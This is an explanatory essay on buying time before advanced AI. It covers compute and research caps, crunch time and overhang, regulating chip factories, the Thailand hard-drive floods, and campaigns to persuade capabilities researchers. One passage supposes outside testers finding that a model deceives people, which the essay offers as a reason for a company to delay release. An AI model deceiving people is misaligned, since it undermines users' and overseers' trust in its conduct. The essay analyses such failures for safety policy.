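# Ways to buy time before advanced AI: slowing developers, chips and research

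## What buying time means and which parts of AI progress can be slowed

Buying time means delaying dangerous AI so that safety work or institutions can catch up. Proposals range from limits on chip factories to agreements among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, or ones close to them. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI becomes more capable. A pause is a slowdown in which a defined activity, such as training larger models, stops for a time.

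The case for delay is that if capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, advances faster than alignment research, someone may build a system that people can neither trust nor stop. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people in charge of them. Delay helps if it benefits safety work more than it increases the danger. It would achieve little if it slowed alignment research as much as everything else, and it also gives people more time to misuse the AI that already exists.

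*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) starts from the premise that safety progress takes time, and that developers need enough time before each new generation of AI to make sure that it will not destroy humanity. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, wants AI systems to do much of the alignment research because human researchers are scarce and slow, but thinks the outcome would still depend on how long those systems had to work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would also give society more time to prepare.

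AI progress in late 2026 is fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The length of task that the best models can complete has been doubling about every four months, but their work on tasks that require judgment lags behind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

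Akash (2022), in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, proposed that about half of all alignment researchers switch to working on delaying dangerous AI. The argument is that a delay gives every alignment researcher more time. With 300 researchers, a person who delays dangerous AI by little more than a day adds as much research time as they would by doing alignment research for a year.

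A reader called Linch replied with a second calculation. Linch guessed that about 30,000 people were advancing capabilities. If one person's effort to slow AI merely cancels one person's effort to advance it, a year of such work delays AI by 1/30,000 of a year. That delay would give 300 researchers a combined hundredth of a researcher-year, a hundred times less than the person would contribute by doing the research directly. Both headcounts were rough guesses, and the reply assumes that each person working to slow AI offsets only one person advancing it. The calculation would not apply to a rule or a shortage that affects all 30,000 at once, so the choice of method matters a good deal.

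### Inputs and levers

AI progress draws on chips, algorithms, researchers and money. Each offers a different place to apply pressure.

Chips supply compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which researchers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A government can limit compute by restricting who makes advanced chips, who buys them, or how large a training run may be. Carlsmith thinks such hardware limits offer real leverage because frontier AI needs so many chips from one very specific supply chain. But a limit on training runs alone misses most of the compute developers use. Felipe Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, puts the final training run at only about a tenth of the compute that a developer uses for research and development, an estimate based mainly on one company in one year. Much of the rest goes to experiments,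 failed runs and producing synthetic training data.

Those experiments yield algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same AI capability with less compute, which makes any fixed hardware limit less effective. Suppose a law caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and researchers then find methods that need half as much compute. A legal run could now produce the capability that previously took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The way to slow algorithmic progress is therefore to limit research, for example by banning certain work, restricting publication, or, as Calero prefers, capping the total compute a company uses for research each year. Officials would find this cap harder to enforce than one on single training runs, because a company could relabel experiments as ordinary service to customers. It also wouldn't stop ideas from spreading between companies.

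Social pressure is aimed at researchers, who can refuse a job or leave one. Campaigners can try to persuade them that capabilities research is dangerous, or make it less respectable. This needs no legislation, but it may become less effective as AI takes over more of the work, because a company whose models run many of its experiments loses less when a person resigns. Anthropic still needs its people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon.

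Money pays for the other inputs to AI progress, and developers earn more of it as their products improve. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 that the figures cover. A company that doesn't spend this income on more compute risks losing customers to one that does. An agreement among developers addresses that fear, since each can hold back knowing the others have agreed to do the same. Governments can also tax compute, which makes further experiments more expensive without forbidding them.

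The inputs can partly substitute for one another. A developer short of chips has more reason to look for efficient methods, and one with plenty of chips can use less efficient methods. Restricting a single input therefore tends to buy less time than that input's share of past progress would suggest.

### Why the length of a delay is not its only measure

A year gained now may be worth less than a year gained just before dangerous AI arrives. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* (2023), an analysis of which kinds of slowdown help, uses the term "crunch time" for the period shortly before developers deploy critical models, the ones on which safety depends. By then researchers can experiment on systems close to the dangerous ones, use those systems for alignment research, and better predict what the critical models will look like. Developers can also spend the extra resources needed to make a particular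 model safe (the "alignment tax"), which they cannot do before that model exists. Governments are likely to be more alert too.

Early time is also useful because safety researchers can train newcomers and officials can prepare laws. Later, the field grows crowded with people seeking influence, and the world may be changing too fast for careful work. Stein-Perlman thinks crunch time is, roughly speaking, more valuable than early time, but leaves open how much more, even for a particular goal.

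Some people go further and argue that developers should get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, includes this view among the objections it collects. The view assumes that developers can tell where the danger begins and will be able to stop there. Calero, who describes a similar "critical window" of capability, doubts the first assumption because people inside the window may be unsure whether they have entered it.

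A temporary slowdown can also shorten crunch time because of overhang, the unused potential (chips, methods or money) that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. While a rule limits the size of training runs, chipmakers keep improving chips and researchers keep finding better methods. Once the rule lapses, the same budget pays for a larger run, and each operation in that run achieves more. According to Calero, capabilities do not return all the way to their old path, but for a while they climb faster than they would have without the pause. If that faster climb falls within crunch time, the pause shortens the period it was meant to protect. The effect grows with the length and strictness of the pause, and fades if crunch time is still far off when the pause ends. The likely size of the jump became one of the main disputes after the 2023 pause letter.

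An invented example shows how much this can matter. Capability starts at zero today and, without a slowdown, rises by 10 points a year. Dangerous AI arrives at 60 points, and crunch time is the time developers take to get from 40 to 60. Each of the three slowdowns below delays dangerous AI by one year.

| Policy | Crunch time begins | Dangerous AI arrives | Length of crunch time |
|---|---|---|---|
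| No slowdown | Year 4 | Year 6 | 24 months |
| One-year pause at 30 points, then the old pace | Year 5 | Year 7 | 24 months |
| 18-month pause at 30 points, then catch-up at 12 points a year | Year 5, month 4 | Year 7 | 20 months |
| No pause, but a pace one-third slower from 40 points on | Year 4 | Year 7 | 36 months |

The value of these delays depends on how useful crunch time is compared with earlier time. Suppose a year of crunch time does as much good as *w* earlier years. The one-year pause then gains one early year, and the slower pace from 40 points on gains the equivalent of *w* early years. The 18-month pause adds 16 months of early time but loses four months of crunch time, for a net gain of (4 − *w*)/3 early years. If *w* is 3, the three policies gain the equivalent of 1, 3 and 1/3 early years respectively. If *w* is above 4, the 18-month pause does more harm than good, even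 though it delays dangerous AI by a year.

Crunch time carries risks that the example leaves out. Calero warns that lingering near dangerous capabilities gives thieves longer to steal a model and other developers longer to reproduce it, so the period helps only if people spend it on useful preparation. The example also assumes a steady pace, which is unrealistic. If AI-assisted research doubled the pace at 40 points, crunch time would fall from 24 months to 12 without anyone choosing it. This is the danger in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), explains that each model brings the next one sooner, which leaves people less time to check that a model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor.

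### Who slows down

The example also assumed a single developer. With several, the effect of a slowdown depends on which ones it applies to. In a unilateral slowdown, one company or country slows while its rivals continue. Suppose a cautious company would reach dangerous AI in year 6 and a careless rival six months later. If the cautious company pauses for a year, the world gains only six months, and the first company to take the most dangerous step is the one less likely to take care over it.

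A leading developer can still use its advantage well by slowing down by no more than its lead over its nearest rival and spending that time on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can do this without anyone else's consent. But Stein-Perlman points out that a lead can be used only once, so a company that uses up a six-month lead today has none left for crunch time. Likewise, if all the leading developers slow down together long before crunch time, outsiders narrow the gap, and the group has less room to slow down again when it would matter more.

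Carlsmith also considers dropping out of the race, where a developer slows or stops even though it will fall behind. Some would do so because they refuse to build advanced AI themselves. A company that drops out can still publish safety research for the remaining developers, but the risk from those developers otherwise stays much the same. That is the reason to seek collective restraint through regulation or agreement. Whether rivals would accept it depends partly on what each expects the others to do.

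Rules that look even-handed can change which developers lead. Stein-Perlman's example is a temporary ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. It would constrain only the developers who can afford such runs, and everyone else could use the time to catch up. More expensive compute would slow all developers about equally, while slowing the spread of ideas would mostly hold back the followers, who rely on the leaders' discoveries. Preserving the gap matters because a few developers with a clear lead can agree on a later slowdown more easily than a dozen at about the same level. It also matters who leads, because a slowdown confined to one country may improve developers' conduct there for a time but still do harm if less careful developers abroad take the lead.

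Because nobody can predict when crunch time will come, Calero prefers measures that officials can tighten or ease to a pause of fixed length. Examples are a tax and a compute cap that rises each year at an adjustable rate. The cap gives more certainty about how much computing takes place, so it suits a harm that might arrive all at once past some threshold. A tax suits harms that grow gradually and gives companies more certainty about cost, but it becomes less effective as they become willing to pay more. Calero would still choose a full pause in some cases, such as if dangerous capabilities emerged without warning, or if preparation took so long that even slow progress would not leave enough time.

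## Slowing Moore's law by regulating chip factories

A limit on chip production would affect careful and careless developers alike, since they all depend on the same few factories. Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay written mostly in 2012, examines whether governments could slow computing by regulating those factories (fabs). Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a leading chip doubles about every two years. For decades, this doubling also made computing steadily cheaper.

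Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that governments can delay some kinds of AI by regulating chip factories, or fabs. He reasons that cheaper computing brings those kinds of AI closer, that cheap computing depends on a small number of very expensive fabs, and that economies of scale will keep production concentrated in them. He thinks a policy with such large side effects would need a very strong case, says he can't make one, and asks only whether the policy would work.

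### A few very expensive factories

Research outside AI partly supports the first step. MIT News describes a working paper on five fields that rely on computing, including weather forecasting, oil exploration and protein folding. Computing power explained 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields, but the returns diminish steeply. Ten times as much computing power improves a three-day weather forecast by only a third of a degree, so forecasters could lose years of hardware progress and do only slightly worse.

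The second step depends on how few companies make chips. When Branwen wrote, fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. About 20 could make the old 130-nanometre generation, but only five could make the newest, at 22 or 20 nanometres. Many well-known firms, such as AMD, only design chips and pay others to make them. Now only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States mass-produce processors at or near the leading edge, and TSMC makes most of the advanced chips for AI.

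Cost is the main reason. The essay gives these figures for a leading fab, in the dollars of the time:

| Year | Cost of a leading fab |
|---|---|
| 1998 | $1.5 billion |
| 2004 | $2 billion |
| 2007 | $3 billion |
| 2010 | $5 billion |
| 2012 | over $9.3 billion (estimate for a TSMC fab) |
| 2015 | over $26 billion (projection for a planned TSMC fab) |
| 2017 | $20 billion (estimate for TSMC's next fab) |
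| 2028 | over $32 billion (projection for a later TSMC generation) |

A single fab costs $26 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project ($25 billion to $30 billion in 2012 dollars).

Under Rock's law, also called Moore's second law, the cost of a fab doubles every three or four years. In the table, it doubles only about every seven years, both from 1998 to 2010 and from 2010 to 2028, when it rises from $5 billion to $32 billion. Branwen quotes a 2003 article whose author thought the rule had already failed, because a fab then cost no more than it had in the late 1990s. Branwen still expected that a leading fab might pass $100 billion, adjusted for inflation, in the 2020s or 2030s. If the cost kept doubling every seven years, it would reach $100 billion around 2040, even without adjusting for inflation. He was right that costs would rise, but the pressure towards concentration has grown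 more slowly than the rule implies.

He also thought rising costs might end Moore's law without any regulation, and cited economic models that put the limit between 2015 and 2025. AI chips have kept improving past those dates.

One objection to the third step is that regulation would drive production into smaller fabs in other places. Branwen replies that small fabs could not compete, because manufacturers learn to make a product more cheaply and reliably as they make more of it. He gives the example of an early computer built at Princeton in the 1940s, for which cheap mass-market vacuum tubes turned out to be more reliable than special long-life ones. Low wages don't help a newcomer much either, since labour accounted for less than 10% of costs in the newer American fabs. Even if companies did move to small, inefficient fabs to avoid regulation, it would still serve its purpose, because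 their chips would cost more and improve more slowly.

### From brain emulation to all advanced AI

Branwen's original aim was narrower than delaying AI. He compared two routes to human-level machine intelligence, whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a particular human brain) and AI written from scratch. Estimates of the computing power needed for emulation ran from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second, depending on whether the simulation tracks groups of neurons or single molecules. AI from scratch might need far less if researchers found efficient methods that evolution had missed. Slower hardware would therefore hold back emulation more, making AI from scratch more likely to come first. Some people wanted that order because they considered emulated minds untrustworthy and dangerous, though Branwen noted that others disagreed.

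The AI that companies went on to build doesn't fit this division, because it is AI from scratch but uses enormous amounts of compute. *Trends in AI*, a set of measurements that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, attributes AI progress mainly to scale. Hardware has passed the lowest estimate for emulation, yet nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 10²¹ operations per second at the low precision that AI uses. People who now want slower chips want to delay the kind of AI that Branwen's policy would have helped to arrive first.

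In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008), Anthony Berglas proposed a ban on making faster computers to delay every kind of advanced AI. He argued that once the necessary ideas are known, a small team of programmers anywhere could build such an AI, but nobody can build a powerful new chip in a garage. He compared chips to plutonium, which governments control because making a bomb is fairly easy for someone who already has it.

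Berglas ideally wanted to destroy existing processors too. He thought a machine like a 1990 desktop, a thousand times weaker than the computers of his day, could run nearly everything useful except games with elaborate graphics. The ban would give researchers more time to make AI safe and might delay disaster by decades or centuries.

Berglas's own account of AI undercuts the proposal. He wrote that hardware rarely limited AI research at the time, because nobody knew how to write the software. He also feared that existing computers might already be powerful enough. If he was right on both points, a ban on faster chips would have done little to stop the final breakthrough. According to a note in Branwen's essay, Berglas later stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively or prevent AI by other means.

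### Whether governments could enforce it

Moore's law had held for about 60 years when Branwen wrote, but he points out that nobody had seriously tried to stop it. Governments had subsidised chip research throughout, first to compete with the Soviet Union and then because computers had become central to the economy. States have abandoned or suppressed important technologies before, as when Ming China ended its long sea voyages and Tokugawa Japan restricted firearms. A government could begin by withdrawing subsidies, then regulate hardware research or fine companies that broke the rules. Illegal chip factories would be hard to hide because they are very large and use a lot of water and power.

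He is also encouraged by how slowly nuclear weapons have spread. In 1960 John F. Kennedy predicted that up to 20 countries might have them by 1964, but half a century later fewer than ten did. Chips would be easier to regulate in one way, because a country can stop after building a few crude bombs, whereas one that wanted to continue Moore's law alone would have to keep doubling chip performance at ever greater cost. But the comparison leaves out demand. Almost every industry buys chips, while few businesses need plutonium, so a limit on chips would have many more opponents.

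Nuclear history also shows how reluctant governments are to act early. While the United States was the only nuclear power, some people proposed a world government with exclusive control of the weapons, but the country chose an arms race. Branwen concludes that governments would do less about AI because its danger was more speculative. He rejects violence by non-state groups as ineffective.

Branwen's other main doubt was China. All the leading fabs were in the United States or allied countries, but a Chinese chip designer expected his country's processors to catch up by about 2031. Branwen thought the Chinese government was unlikely to join an agreement to hold chips back, because its legitimacy depended on economic growth, large chip companies would lobby against limits, and officials tended to see international agreements as rules that other countries had written for their own benefit.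 A regime limited to the United States and its allies would work only as long as China stayed behind, which is also true of US export controls.

### What the Thailand floods did to hard drives

Branwen looked at the neighbouring hard drive industry to find out whether an interruption in production delays progress or only pauses it. In October 2011, floods in Thailand closed factories in a region that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. Shipments fell 29% in the last quarter of the year. Eddy (2012) reported in *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods* that analysts expected output to recover by the third quarter of 2012 but prices to stay above their old level until 2014. Backblaze, an online backup company, wrote in *Farming Hard Drives* (2012) that the price of one model rose from $129 to $349 in two weeks.

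In March 2011, Branwen paid $51 for a 1.5-terabyte drive. He assumed that the price of storage halves every year, a version of Kryder's law, so a drive of that size should have cost about $25 a year later. It cost about $100, four times the expected price. That amounts to two missed halvings, or a setback of two years.

Researchers could have gone on improving drives while the factories were closed. In that case prices might have fallen unusually fast afterwards, until they were back on the old trend. Branwen predicted that this would not happen, and that prices would merely halve every year from their new, higher level. Even that was too optimistic:

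| Date | Predicted gigabytes per dollar | Actual gigabytes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.6 | 22.3 |
| August 2013 | 40.0 | 23.3 |
| March 2014 | 53.6 | 30.0 |
| August 2014 | 79.0 | 33.0 |

In August 2014 a dollar bought 33 gigabytes, hardly more than the 29 it had bought before the floods.

Backblaze's accounts point to a similar delay. In a follow-up post, the company reported that it paid 4.4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011, as much as 6.4 cents during the shortage, and 4.4 cents again only in September 2013. Retail data in Tom's Hardware's *HDDs Return to Pre-Flood Prices* also show prices returning to their old level. Even at that level, buyers were paying much more for storage than they would have if the earlier trend had continued.

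Much of the growing gap in the table comes from the assumption that prices halve every year. Backblaze figures that Branwen quotes show prices falling only 45% in the two years to January 2011, a rate that halves them about every 2.3 years. From March 2013 to August 2014, the actual prices in the table fell at a rate that halves them about every 2.5 years. So the fall in drive prices seems to have been set back roughly two years and then to have resumed at close to its earlier pace, without catching up. That pattern fits Branwen's main claim better than his own forecasts do. The later slowdown is harder to blame on the floods, because Backblaze's costs fell just 26% in the two years to January 2017, long after the factories had reopened.

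The industry also consolidated at the same time, as three mergers in 2011 and 2012 reduced the number of drive makers from five to three. Supply Chain HQ's *Hard disk drive prices will remain high until 2014* (2012) attributed the lasting high prices to these mergers, which gave each remaining maker less reason to cut its prices.

*Mergers and innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2021) tested this by estimating how the drive makers would have fared without the mergers, using makers of flash storage for comparison. Research spending as a share of revenue was about 2.5 percentage points higher than that estimate. New drives cost no more per gigabyte than expected, and less on some assumptions. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) modelled the industry's longer consolidation, from a dozen makers to three in 20 years. According to Bennato and colleagues'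 summary, it found that mergers do little harm to innovation while at least three competitors remain.

These results weaken the merger explanation but don't rule it out. The floods and the mergers came within months of each other, so the period before the mergers took effect includes some of the highest prices of the shortage, which makes later prices look low by comparison. The price estimate also relies on only eight flash companies.

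Weak demand is another possible explanation. Backblaze wondered whether the shift from desktops and laptops to tablets had permanently changed the market. This shift could explain why makers improved their drives more slowly in later years, since they had less to gain from investing. Weak demand does not explain the high prices of 2012 well, because fewer buyers would normally push prices down.

Branwen accepts that the hard drive industry had peculiarities, such as long-term contracts with computer makers, but argues that the chip industry has its own and that outsiders discover them only after a disruption. That is a good reason to expect surprises, but not to expect a two-year delay in particular. AI chips also differ from hard drives in that demand for them is rising very fast, which gives manufacturers a strong incentive to make up lost production.

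Branwen's example from memory chips, which are closer to processors, is just as hard to interpret. After an accident at a Japanese supplier in July 1993, the average spot price of memory rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte in four weeks. Manufacturers found substitutes for the missing material within a week, but the shortage lasted until the end of 1995. An industry analyst Branwen quotes attributed its length to other causes, since a shortage had already been developing.

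In the mid-2000s, manufacturers could no longer make each processor much faster, so they began to put several processing cores on a chip. *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), a summary of research at MIT, reports that companies whose software was ill-suited to the new chips benefited much less from later improvements. AI benefited from the change because a neural network's calculations divide easily among many cores. A slowdown in general computing can therefore hurt many businesses but barely affect AI.

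### How much slower chips would slow AI now

By some measures, progress in computing has been slowing for years. The number of calculations per unit of energy doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009, but every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*. AI companies made up for this by buying more chips.

Epoch AI's figures show that much of the growth in training compute comes from spending. The compute used for frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of those runs 3.5-fold. Performance per dollar has improved by only 49% a year since 2023, and in bursts. It hardly changed from 2023 to the middle of 2024, yet in 2023 the computing power companies added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. That period is a more direct test for AI than the floods, and it suggests that a temporary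 halt in performance-per-dollar improvements does little to restrain developers with money to spend.

A limit on the quantity of chips would have a different effect. Since 2024, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose this rate had always applied and would continue without regulation, and nobody retires old chips. The world would then have 6.25 times as much AI compute in two years as it has today. The table compares two rules that would delay reaching that level, assuming buyers' budgets grew as before wherever the rule allowed it.

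| Rule | Time until the world has 6.25 times today's AI compute |
|---|---|
| No new rule | 2 years |
| Performance per dollar stops improving | 2 years 8 months |
| Computing power sold each quarter stops growing | 5 years 9 months |

Stopping Moore's law would delay advanced AI by eight months, while holding chip output constant would delay it by almost four years. Branwen's argument about concentrated production therefore supports limiting output better than it supports limiting progress, which his title proposes. Either limit would also create a smaller overhang of unused hardware than a pause in training would.

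Developers can't make up for slow chips indefinitely by spending more. If AI budgets stopped growing, additional compute would come mainly from better performance per dollar, so regulating chip improvements would matter much more. Algorithmic progress is a more lasting problem for this approach. A chip shortage would slow the experiments behind that progress without stopping it, and Branwen's original plan assumed that AI from scratch might advance in this way. Regulation could therefore delay dangerous AI by much less than it delays compute.

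Regulating chip factories would harm many people outside AI companies. Branwen concedes that limits on chips would amount to a minimum price for computing, which would hurt makers of small, cheap devices and buyers in poor countries, and upset business plans that rely on falling prices. He adds that poverty and slower economic growth kill people. The hard-drive shortage is a small example. Backblaze spent $2.31 million on drives in the two years after the floods, 30% more than it would have spent if prices had followed their old trend, even though its staff bought cheaper external drives and took them apart. IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand’s Flood* reports that the shortage also cut the profits of computer, chip and memory companies around the world.

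The largest AI systems now run on specialised data-centre chips, so regulators could limit those without restricting the chips in phones or cars. This would still make compute scarcer for alignment researchers, who would have to outbid AI developers for it unless governments reserved a share for them.

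## Persuading and shaming capabilities researchers

In April 2022 a user called lc on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI risk, proposed an organised effort to persuade the people doing the most advanced capabilities research to stop. Unlike limits on chips, which slow researchers down whatever they believe, this approach depends on changing their minds.

lc's model was Israel's response to Iran's nuclear programme. Israel has built missile defences but doubts that they would stop every weapon, so it also tries to delay the programme through its allies' sanctions, sabotage and attempts to win over Iranian scientists. lc argued that Israeli strategists would be unmoved by the point that Iran will get the bomb eventually. It may never get one, and every day without it is a gain for the people it would threaten. In this analogy alignment research corresponds to the missile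 defences, so the less someone expects from it, the more effort they should put into delay. lc borrowed only the persuasion, and wrote of nonviolent resistance.

The plan depends on a small number of people being responsible for most of the progress. lc thought that a handful of labs, especially DeepMind, produced most of the ideas that brought advanced AI closer. If one of their researchers leaves, changes field or keeps a result private, everyone who would have built on that work has to wait. People who are persuaded but keep their jobs can still help by pushing their employer towards alignment research and stronger safeguards.

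lc had tried this once, on EleutherAI, a nonprofit collective that builds language models and releases them to the public. Its members already took alignment seriously. In their online chat, lc criticised a blog post in which they had explained a technique for improving language models, and then argued with the researcher Leo Gao and a few others for about an hour. Some conceded that publishing the post had been a mistake, and some admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing impressive work. The group soon began using its models for alignment research, as it had already hinted it would. lc did not know whether the conversation had contributed, or whether the group's earlier work had sped up AI at all. An institution could do better, lc thought, by comparing different approaches, talking to people more than once and helping them find other careers.

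lc also named conditions under which the plan would fail. If compute became the only obstacle, or if everyone knew that $1 billion to $10 billion was enough to build human-level AI, the labs would have no secrets left to withhold. The first condition is much closer to holding in 2026. Scale now accounts for most AI progress, by Epoch AI's reckoning, and several companies know how to train frontier models.

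### From private argument to stigma

lc's conversation was about the gentlest kind of pressure there is. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on slowing down AI, lists a range of others. People can decline to work on capabilities themselves and ask colleagues to do the same. They can use negotiation, payments or public reproof on researchers who disagree with them. They can help researchers who fear their own work to refuse it together. Campaigners can also try to make dangerous AI work disreputable in general, through demonstrations, opinion pieces or fiction, in the hope that this will influence job choices, company policies and eventually laws.

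Grace points out that a norm can survive even if few people accept the reasons for it, because anyone who fails to condemn a violation risks being condemned too. A campaign to stigmatize capabilities research could therefore affect thousands of researchers after convincing only some of them. But people who follow a norm without knowing the reasons for it may apply it badly. They might shun alignment researchers who need to experiment on large models, or stop objecting to capabilities research once companies give it a more respectable name.

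Grace gives several examples of fields slowed by concerns about safety or ethics. The closest to lc's proposal is genetic engineering. In the 1970s the researchers themselves organised a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms), then agreed at the Asilomar conference on guidelines that still prohibited certain work. Scientists in most countries also avoid cloning people or editing the genes of embryos that will be born, without an explicit international agreement. Grace thinks stigma has clearly slowed research on human intelligence, though she is less sure that this work would have had much economic value.

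These examples don't show how much stigma slowed each field. That would require estimating how fast the field would have moved without it, and several of the fields also faced legal restrictions. China imprisoned the scientist who edited the genes of babies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. The recombinant DNA researchers also had an advantage over AI campaigners, because they were restraining a young field that did not yet have an industry behind it.

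In the 1940s, Leo Szilard and his fellow physicists wanted to keep nuclear research from helping Germany, so they arranged for journals to record who had made a discovery first and release the details later. This let physicists delay publication without losing credit. A similar arrangement could have made it easier for the EleutherAI members who liked to publish impressive work to hold it back. It would have less effect on a company that already keeps its methods secret and earns money by using them.

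### A programme of outreach

Later in 2022 Akash, whose case for moving alignment researchers into buying time appeared earlier, co-wrote suggestions for what they could do, under the username Orpheus16. *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022) gave priority to three activities: conversations with researchers at the leading labs, demonstrations of alignment failures, and events that bring those researchers together with alignment specialists. It also recommended clearer written arguments, criticism of the alignment methods that labs rely on, safety standards, and support for the labs' own safety teams.

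A demonstration would buy time by giving a company a specific reason to wait. For example, if outside testers found that a new model deceives people in some situations, the company could postpone its release and work with the testers on a remedy. Events would work more slowly, by building trust between people at different organisations. One precedent was a retreat where Anthropic brought researchers together to discuss interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

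The plan assumed that human-level AI was probably 5 to 15 years away, that its arrival depended largely on the culture of the main labs, and that existing alignment methods would probably fail. Orpheus16 and colleagues warned that poorly prepared outreach could confuse researchers or lose their respect, and asked people to contact them before trying anything risky.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought about half the proposals would do harm if many people attempted them. His main objection was that few people could argue the case well. He had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on alignment, and he found clear flaws in all but two of their arguments. Many could not explain why a more capable version of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, would not keep doing what users wanted. He estimated that about 50 people in the world could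 pass his test. Bad arguments might still frighten researchers into slowing down, but he did not want to rely on what he called a "mass delusion" to buy time.

He expected little from the other activities either. He thought the most widely shared demonstration would probably not be the most accurate one, and might teach people to fear the wrong failure. He expected that published criticism of alignment methods had made almost no difference to the wider field, and that researchers who did notice it might conclude that alignment specialists disagreed too much to be worth hearing. He approved of safety standards and coordination between labs, but thought people should pursue them by joining the labs' safety teams, who knew the constraints and could discuss confidential work.

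Another reader, JanB, replied that most people had never practised making the case and could perhaps learn in one to three months. Shah doubted that many would try. LawrenceC agreed that the average attempt at direct outreach would probably be slightly harmful, but thought Shah undervalued a general sense that the risk is real. Shah answered that this sense can lead to the wrong precautions. For example, people who conclude that AI is unreliable might keep it away from nuclear weapons and then stop worrying about general-purpose models.

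Shah's test measured how many people could persuade one demanding expert, who also graded the attempts, so it provides little evidence about what would persuade a typical engineer. His objection to involving many people is harder to answer. Akash's original calculation assumed that each person would add a small delay, but if most newcomers argue badly, adding more of them could reduce the total delay.

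Koen Holtman, also an alignment researcher, objected to the choice of audience. He argued that researchers at a lab do not control how others use their inventions, and that when one lab withholds a model, another soon publishes something as good. He said anyone who expects a lab to invent human-level AI soon should focus on its managers. He thought users and the officials who regulate them mattered even more.

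### Whom the pressure drives away

Pressure can fail even when campaigners choose the right people. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied to lc that accusing researchers of hastening the apocalypse will only annoy them and lead them to dismiss better arguments later. He advised treating them as future allies. He thought bluntness might be safe with people who already accept the danger, which was probably why the EleutherAI conversation had gone well. Another reader added that most researchers at DeepMind or OpenAI did not share EleutherAI's views. lc accepted that campaigners would have to adapt their approach to each lab.

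Another commenter had long opposed calls for a ban, drawing a comparison with fossil fuels. Governments struggle to limit emissions even though climate scientists almost all agree about the harm. In AI, the acknowledged experts work for the industry, as if petroleum engineers were the only authorities on the climate, so the commenter thought campaigners had to avoid antagonising them. The commenter later changed position, partly because human-level AI now seemed likely around 2030 instead of 2040, which left less time to be patient.

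Successful persuasion has a drawback, since the people most likely to leave are those who already worry about safety. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 worry about the danger, and a campaign persuades a quarter of the worried researchers to resign but only 1% of the others. The lab loses 58 people, or about 6% of its staff, and can hire replacements. But 50 of those who leave are among the 200 people most likely to object to a reckless decision.

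lc was unimpressed by this objection. A capabilities researcher's good intentions matter little, lc argued, if the person's daily work brings the danger closer, and nobody would tell an Iranian nuclear scientist to stay in post as a check on more radical colleagues. lc did not want alignment researchers at DeepMind to leave. That exception deals with part of the problem, but a worried engineer on a capabilities team may still be able to report a danger that outsiders cannot see.

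The same selection can happen between companies. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose objections the AI Impacts essay summarises, argued that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, letting reckless ones get ahead. Pressure from American campaigners would also fall mainly on American labs. He also thought that campaigning for delay would mean breaking cooperation with capabilities researchers, who were friends of the safety community and whose goodwill helped it influence the labs.

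Grace argues that asking for caution about a technology that could kill everyone does not betray the people building it. If anything, she says, building it is the "defection". She accepts that capabilities researchers might retaliate against people who campaign for delay, and that campaigners should weigh that risk. But she answers the moral complaint better than the strategic one, because safety researchers could still lose access to labs, even if unfairly.

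Money also makes researchers harder to persuade. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public at a target valuation of $2 trillion, has reportedly asked job applicants how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. According to Fortune (2026), one candidate admitted that they would not be happy. A researcher in that position may accept every argument about the danger and still stand to lose a lot of money by acting on it.

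### The July 2026 petition

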